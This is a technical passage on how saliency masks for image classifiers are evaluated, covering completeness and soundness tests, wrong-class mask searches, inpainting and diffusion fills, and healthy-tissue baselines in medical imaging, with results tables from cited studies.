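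The networks agree on the original image and the blurred bird but not on the noise-filled version. They have the same design and training data, so their different responses to noise must come from chance in training. The covered area should be outlined by hand, because a mask optimized on one of the networks would work best on that network and exaggerate the disagreement.

Separately optimized masks can differ between networks without any of them being wrong, since one network may use the first of two duplicate pixels and another may use the second. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because networks of the same design can share a weakness. Jain and colleagues' ResNet, for example, tended to classify blacked-out pictures as crossword puzzles. Changing only the starting weights would not reveal a shared weakness like this, so at least one network should have a different design. Using published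 weights avoids training new networks, but published networks often differ in their training methods as well as their starting weights.

### Searching for masks of the wrong class

A preservation mask that keeps the "robin" score high is less convincing if the same search can also find a mask that gives the photograph a high "goldfish" score. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a test in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, using two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it cannot prove false ones. Similarly, a saliency method should be able to justify the labels the network considers likely (completeness) but not the others (soundness).

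Let p be the network's probability for a label on the whole picture. Let g be the label's insertion score, using probabilities and a grey fill. Then:

completeness = min(1, max(g, 0.01) / p)

soundness = min(1, max(p, 0.001) / g)

The small constants prevent labels with negligible probabilities from dominating the result. Gupta and colleagues make a mask for every label, take the worst value for each picture, and average these values over the pictures.

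In one example from CIFAR-10, a network gave a photograph a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". A mask made for "frog" had an insertion score of 0.71, so its soundness was only about 0.001. The search for the mask had used a smoothness penalty, so such a penalty does not always prevent masks like this.

The table shows average results for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures from ten ImageNet classes. The standard method of Gupta and colleagues replaces pixels with those of another training picture and uses a coarse, smooth mask.

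| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gupta and colleagues, standard | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same, weaker smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The same, full-resolution mask | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| The same, grey fill | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random ranking | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Smoothness and low resolution greatly improve soundness and reduce completeness only slightly. The 2017 method scores lower on soundness than a random ranking, so there is reason for caution about its masks. Its low completeness may be partly due to the test, which always fills with grey and needs a ranking of pixels, while the standard 2017 masks use blur and leave many pixels tied.

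A method can pass the soundness test without finding better evidence. Phang and colleagues' method makes one mask for the most likely label and returns it for every other label, so it never makes a mask specifically to support a wrong label. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own masks, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall.

A convincing mask for a wrong class also doesn't prove that the network is reacting to strange inputs. In the three-pixel example with a black fill, the pixels contribute 2.0, 0.9 and −0.2 to the score. Keeping only the third makes the total negative, which supports the opposite answer, although the classifier is linear and responds sensibly to every input. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the features are in random order and the mask must be a single, long enough run of consecutive features, it will very probably support the classifier's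 actual answer. A long run is like a large random sample of the evidence, so its total usually has the same sign as the total for all the features.

The test can also penalize a mask for a reasonable result when a picture contains several objects. For one ImageNet picture, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. A mask for the computer had an insertion score of 0.29, so its soundness was 0.44. But if the picture contains both objects, hiding the desk should make "desktop computer" more likely.

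It is best to choose wrong classes that are clearly absent from the picture. For a robin photograph, one could search for preservation masks for ten such classes, with the same fill, area, smoothness and number of steps as the robin mask. At 300 steps each, this takes 3,000 runs of the classifier and no retraining. If the robin mask reaches a probability of 0.90 and none of the others exceeds 0.05, the search cannot produce a high probability for just any class. But if the mask for an absent class such as goldfish reaches 0.85, the robin's 0.90 is weak evidence that the marked region matters. The wrong classes should include some that the classifier tends to predict from the fill, such as jigsaw puzzle for grey patches, because those are the easiest to produce by accident.

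## Using generated or fitted content as the fill

Blur, noise and flat colours leave a patch rarely found in ordinary photographs. A generative model can instead paint the leaves that might be behind the robin, which keeps the masked image plausible. But it can also paint another robin, and then the covered region looks unimportant even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

### Averaging over plausible contents

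Ideally, the score for a masked image would reflect everything that could plausibly fill the gap. Chang and colleagues write this as an average:

P(c | kept pixels) = E_r[ P_c(m · x + (1 − m) · r) ],  with r drawn from p(r | kept pixels)

The distribution p assigns a probability to each possible content of the gap, given the remaining pixels. Suppose the mask covers a robin in a garden. Nine out of ten plausible completions show leaves, and the classifier gives each of them a "robin" probability of 0.02. Because gardens sometimes contain robins, the tenth shows another robin and gets 0.98, which raises the average to 0.116.

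Nobody can compute this average exactly for real photographs. Prediction difference analysis, an older method that removes one patch at a time, approximates it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this method needs a model of the missing pixels given the others. An inpainter provides a rough model of this kind, but many inpainters return only one completion per mask, so the score in this example would be either 0.02 or 0.98.

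FIDO, the method of Chang and colleagues, averages log-odds instead of probabilities in its search. In this example, the average is −3.11, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.043, so the occasional second robin counts for less than it should.

Even with a perfect average over completions, a mask that covers only the robin's head hardly changes the score, because nearly every plausible completion puts a head back. A deletion mask then has to cover most of the bird, even if the classifier uses only the beak. This is the same problem as with the copied pixel. An inpainter built to remove objects instead estimates what the scene would look like without the bird. *ControlFill* (2025) treats removing and creating objects as separate tasks. It teaches removal with training masks that never cover a foreground object, and the resulting model paints fewer new objects into large holes than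 one trained with random masks.

### Why a continuous mask fits badly

An inpainter needs a specification of which pixels are missing, and a mask value of 0.5 doesn't clearly mark a pixel as missing or present. Blending the robin equally with inpainted leaves produces a double exposure, which is no more natural than a grey patch.

Some inpainters break down on such values in a more basic way. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, optimized masks for mammograms with an inpainter made of partial convolutions. Each of its layers computes, for a small window of pixels X with mask values M:

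output = W · (X ⊙ M) / sum(M) + b

W and b are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. With a binary mask, the division compensates for missing pixels. But if every mask value in the window is 0.5, the halving and the division cancel out, and the output is the same as for an untouched picture. If one pixel has a mask value of 0.01 and the others have 0, the layer recovers that pixel at full strength. The search would have to set the mask values to exactly 0 before the inpainter stopped using the original.

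Applying a threshold before inpainting avoids this but hides part of the gradient. With an inpainter, the fill r depends on the mask, so the derivative of the blend gains a second term:

∂f_c/∂m(u) = D(u) + Σ_v (1 − m(v)) · Σ_k G_k(v) · ∂r_k(v)/∂m(u)

The extra term describes how uncovering pixel u changes what the inpainter generates elsewhere. Uncovering a beak may lead it to generate the rest of a bird. A threshold makes this term zero almost everywhere, so the search doesn't account for these changes. This may also explain why Chang and colleagues got such different results from different thresholds.

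Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have a related difficulty. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). Active galactic nuclei identification using diffusion-based inpainting* (2025) explains that such a model expects the whole picture to have the same noise level and has no way of telling which pixels to leave alone. The common solution, RePaint, adds the right amount of noise to the known pixels at every step and combines them with the generated ones:

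x_t = m · x_t(known) + (1 − m) · x_t(generated)

This works for binary masks, but at m = 0.5 the two independent noises partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the blended noise falls to 71 per cent of the level the model was trained on.

### A mask that grows two cells at a time

Agarwal and Nguyen avoid intermediate values by growing a binary mask:

1. Start with a grid of 28 × 28 cells, all set to keep the picture. Each cell covers 8 × 8 pixels.
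2. Compute the gradient of the class probability with respect to each cell.
3. Switch the two cells with the largest gradients from "keep" to "replace".
4. Refill the whole replaced region with the inpainter, using the new mask.
5. Stop if the class probability has fallen to chance, which is 0.001 for ImageNet and 0.003 for Places365, a dataset of scenes. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The method has no area penalty, smoothness penalty, jitter or fixed number of steps. Cells never switch back, so an early mistake stays in the mask.

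Agarwal and Nguyen do not explain whether the fill r keeps the known pixels unchanged or is the inpainter's raw output, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose. If r keeps the known pixels, x − r is zero in every cell that is still available, and the blend formula gives all these cells a gradient of zero. The raw output redraws the known pixels slightly differently, so it would give nonzero gradients, but they would partly reflect redrawing errors. Choosing cells by the size of the gradient and ignoring its sign can select a cell whose replacement raises the score.

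The table shows the results for 2,000 pictures from each dataset, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. Lower values are better.

| Method | Fill | Localization error, ImageNet | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of 2017 | Blur | 29.35% | 0.165 | 0.201 |
| Growing mask | Blur | 24.40% | 0.153 | 0.198 |
| Growing mask | Inpainting | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.187 |
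| FIDO | Inpainting | 27.90% | 0.164 | 0.199 |
| LIME | Grey | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME | Inpainting | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 |

Nearly all the gain in localization came from the new search, which lowered the error by 4.95 points with the same blur. Inpainting lowered it by another 0.37 points, or about 7 of the 2,000 pictures. The gain from the search may be overstated, because Agarwal and Nguyen started their version of the 2017 method from random values instead of the central disc.

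Inpainting contributed more to the deletion score, accounting for about two thirds of the improvement on ImageNet and three quarters on Places365. The test replaced pixels with grey, so masks made with the inpainter had no advantage from a matching fill. Agarwal and Nguyen state that their mask method beat all the others on this score, but LIME with inpainting is ahead on both datasets in their figures.

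Agarwal and Nguyen also tested grids of 28, 56 and 112 cells per side. With inpainting, the rank correlation between the resulting maps rose from 0.52 to 0.70, although their structural similarity hardly changed. In an earlier attempt, adding the inpainter to the 2017 search did not improve its maps. They suspect that the area and smoothness penalties leave the inpainted content too little influence.

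### Removing an object or inventing its background

Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill-v1, the same inpainter that FIDO uses under the name Contextual Attention. They outlined the birds in 50 photographs and used the inpainter to fill either the area inside the outline or everything outside it. The results looked realistic when it filled the inside, but when it filled the outside, it added feathers and beaks to the background.

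DeepFill-v1 learned to fill holes from their surroundings. This works well when a mask removes an object, because the surroundings are background. When the mask keeps only the object, the inpainter has little else to work from and can fill the background with the object's texture, such as a bird's feathers. A preservation search then gets a high score partly from that generated texture, so the mask can shrink. This may be one reason why FIDO's masks with this inpainter were so small.

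Agarwal and Nguyen therefore recommend the deletion objective, unlike Chang and colleagues. The growing mask outperforms FIDO, but the two methods also search differently, so their comparison doesn't establish which objective is better.

Newer inpainters may not solve the problem. *IS-Diff* (2025) reports that diffusion inpainting can fail when the hole is large, and improves the results by starting from noise that matches the statistics of the visible region. This suits ordinary photo editing, but in a preservation search the visible region is the robin, so the generated background could take on the robin's colours.

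The outline of the hole can also reveal the removed object. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) trains an inpainter to give similar results when the mask changes shape, because such models can otherwise learn to rely on the mask's shape. For example, a bird-shaped hole might lead the inpainter to draw a bird. Widening the hole by a few pixels makes its outline less informative and removes leftover edges of the object.

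### When the inpainter restores the evidence

Picard and colleagues object to inpainting even when the picture looks perfect. They consider a model that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If a mask covers part of the snow, the inpainter fills the gap with more snow, and the score stays high. If the mask covers the dog, the inpainter adds snow there too, which can raise the score. The search would never mark the snow, even though the model relies on it.

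The exact average would do better if the mask covered all the snow. Suppose that 40 per cent of plausible backgrounds for a husky are snowy, and that the model gives "husky" a probability of 0.95 with snow and 0.10 without. Covering all the snow then lowers the average probability from 0.95 to 0.44. But a few white pixels left at the edge would make almost every completion snowy again, and a search that starts with small regions may never reach a mask large enough to help. A grey fill does not have this problem. Using an inpainter to replace a suspected background cue with a specific alternative, such as grass, is more informative.

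Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks, one scattered and one structured, from which a diffusion inpainter produces nearly the same picture, so their deletion scores are nearly the same too. The score depends on both the inpainter and the classifier. If the inpainter can rebuild the robin from scattered pixels, the mask partly shows which pixels the inpainter needs to do so.

Repeating a test with a different inpainter gives some idea of how much the result depends on the inpainter. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from pictures to compare which ones matter in descriptions by people and by vision-language models. It made the edited pictures with the diffusion model Nano Banana 2, then remade all 1,306 with an older type of inpainter, and the main difference between people and models remained. It also warns that a generative editor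 may change content outside the mask. A mask search can prevent this by copying the original pixels back outside the mask.

Major and colleagues tested their inpainter with a classifier that separated mammograms with and without masses with an AUC of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Refilling random areas of healthy tissue, which should have little effect, lowered the AUC only to 0.88. But refilling the masses lowered it only to 0.83, which means much of the evidence survived. The refilled areas may have covered only parts of the masses, or the classifier may also use the surrounding tissue.

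### The cost, and recent work with diffusion models

DeepFill-v1 takes about 0.2 seconds to inpaint a picture on a graphics card, so it adds about 20 seconds when a growing mask takes 98 rounds to replace a quarter of the picture. FIDO took about a minute per picture in 2018. Refilling the picture at each of 300 search steps with a diffusion model that uses 50 denoising steps would require 15,000 runs of the model, or 60,000 with four completions per search step.

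This may be why no method from 2025 or 2026 seems to optimize a saliency mask with a diffusion inpainter as its fill. The closest method is *MaskDiME* (2026), which edits a picture until the classifier's prediction changes. It adds noise to the picture, then removes the noise step by step while gradients steer the result towards another class. Binary masks, updated at each step, restrict where the picture can change. *MedDiME* (2026) does the same for medical images in a compressed representation, which takes less computation.

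The edited region in these methods means something different from a deletion mask. The gradient determines the new content, so the region shows where a plausible edit could turn a robin into a goldfinch, not whether the robin score would stay high without the original pixels.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also deliberately adds evidence for another class. It uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest so that they resemble the classifier's second most likely class, then checks whether the prediction changes to that class. This separated good maps from bad ones more consistently than deleting, blurring or averaging the pixels. The result still depends on how well the diffusion model can draw the second class within the shape of the repainted region.

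### A picture fitted to mean nothing to the network

Picard and colleagues conclude that a fill should depend on the model but not on the picture being explained. They search for an image whose features in the penultimate layer are all zero:

φ* = argmin over φ of ‖h(F⁻¹(A · e^{iφ}))‖²

r = F⁻¹(A · e^{iφ*})

Here h gives the features of the penultimate layer. As in the section on blur, the formula treats a picture as a sum of striped patterns. A holds the average strength of each pattern in the dataset, φ holds the patterns' positions, and F⁻¹ adds the patterns together to form the picture. The search changes only the positions, which keeps the frequencies similar to those of real photographs. If the features reach zero, the class scores are just the last layer's constants, so the fill as a whole gives no evidence for any class.

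This fill avoids the husky problem because it contains no snow copied from the picture. It also suits continuous masks because r stays the same throughout the search. The same fill can be used for every picture the model classifies. In deletion and insertion tests, it removed more information than the standard fills did at the same distance from the training data.

Part of this advantage may come from Picard and colleagues' distance measure, which seems to omit the division by length and so favours features near zero. In the earlier two-feature example, a picture with features of (0.01, 0) lies 4.99 from the nearest training image, closer than the grey picture at 5.83. Dividing by length would put both pictures at the same distance, far above the threshold.

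The search may also get stuck in a poor solution and fail to reach zero. In a standard vision transformer, the last normalization step makes exact zeros practically unreachable. A fill that produces zero features on its own may still add evidence when it covers half a picture, because its texture and edges interact with what remains. Each model needs its own fill, so comparing two models' masks would also mean comparing two fills. Picard and colleagues tested the fill on existing saliency maps, and its effect on an optimized mask is unknown.

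### Healthy tissue as the fill

Medical images allow a more specific definition of absence, because doctors know what the same organ looks like without the disease. *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images* (Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019) trains an autoencoder on healthy images only. Given a diseased retina or brain, the autoencoder tends to produce a similar healthy one, which serves as the fill. It receives the whole image and no mask, so the fill stays fixed while the mask changes, and a continuous mask works as usual.

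This gave the best results of the five methods they compared. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, is more cautious. On the retinal scans, the healthy fill did best, followed by blur and then a constant colour, but none of the methods gave satisfactory explanations.

Major and colleagues trained their inpainter on healthy mammograms. Their masks covered about 2 per cent of the breast and tended to follow the edges of masses. On average, the centres of the marked regions were 137 pixels from the centre of the mass, in scans of 576 × 448 pixels. Without the penalties on size and smoothness, the distance rose to 163 pixels, about the same as for a plain gradient map. Major and colleagues did not test blur or noise fills, so it is unclear how much the healthy fill helped. The score terms in their printed loss have the wrong sign, since minimizing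 them would make the disease more likely. In *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020), Lenis, Major and colleagues later reduced the computation by training a network to find the region in a single pass.

A fill of zeros can look like the disease itself. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus. Some disorders appear as missing pressure, so the method misses them when the fill is zeros. They require a fill to give little evidence for the disease, look clinically plausible and stay close to the original image.

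They tested this with integrated gradients, using a healthy version of each image as the starting point. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell outside the region experts had marked as diseased, so lower values are better.

| Starting image | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blur, σ = 20 | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
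| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The generated healthy versions did best overall, but most of the attribution still fell outside the marked region. On chest X-rays, where the generators sometimes failed to produce a convincing healthy image, blur did about as well.

Using a healthy version as the fill can also produce the expected answer by construction. Geiger and colleagues prove that a perfect healthy version gives no attribution to healthy pixels, but this is because x − r is zero there, whatever the classifier does. Suppose a classifier recognizes sick patients by a label that one hospital prints on its scans. If the healthy version keeps the label, the attribution map would highlight the lesion and never the label. Running the classifier on the complete healthy version would reveal this, because the disease score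 would stay high.

### Gaussian noise against generative paths

Generative models have also become popular in integrated gradients, where they replace the straight path from a baseline to the picture with a curved one through more realistic images. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) tests whether this helps, using three datasets and two classifiers. The table gives averages over the six combinations of dataset and classifier.

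| Baseline and path | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Diffusion model, curved | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Flow model, curved | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One Gaussian noise image, straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 noise images, straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The generative methods beat the black baseline, but so did plain noise, which needs no generator. Each generative path starts from a noise image computed for that picture. When Kavak and Wachinger swapped these noise images between pictures and used straight paths, the deletion score improved in all twelve comparisons. Most of the benefit attributed to the generators therefore seems to come from starting with noise instead of black.

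These results concern paths, so they do not show that noise is a better mask fill than inpainting. The generators here never replaced an object with background, and every path ended at the complete image. Geiger and colleagues also got poor results from noise on medical images, but they used a single draw of a different kind of noise and a measure that gives higher scores for overlap with the disease. The need for a control that takes little compute, such as Agarwal and Nguyen's growing mask with blur, does apply to masks.

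### When a generated fill is worth its cost

An inpainter is most useful when it was trained on similar images, the deletion mask covers a compact object, and the aim is to find out whether that object matters at all. It is a poor choice for small preservation masks, for background cues such as snow, and for finding which part of an object the classifier uses.

It is often enough to use the inpainter only after the search. One can optimize the mask with a fill that takes little compute, make it binary, widen it slightly and refill the hole 20 times. With a 50-step diffusion model, this takes 1,000 runs instead of 15,000. If the completions show leaves and the robin score falls, the drop does not depend on a grey patch or blur. If the score stays high, one can inspect the completions to see whether the inpainter has painted another bird or the mask has missed some of the evidence. Refilling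 a hole of the same shape elsewhere in the picture shows how much the inpainter changes the score by itself.

Running the whole search with an inpainter makes more sense when simple fills resemble evidence, as zeros do in manometry, or when masks from several simple fills disagree and none of the masks keeps its effect after refilling. The same search should also be run with blur or a flat colour, because otherwise an improvement could come from the search rather than the inpainter, as most of the localization gain did for Agarwal and Nguyen.
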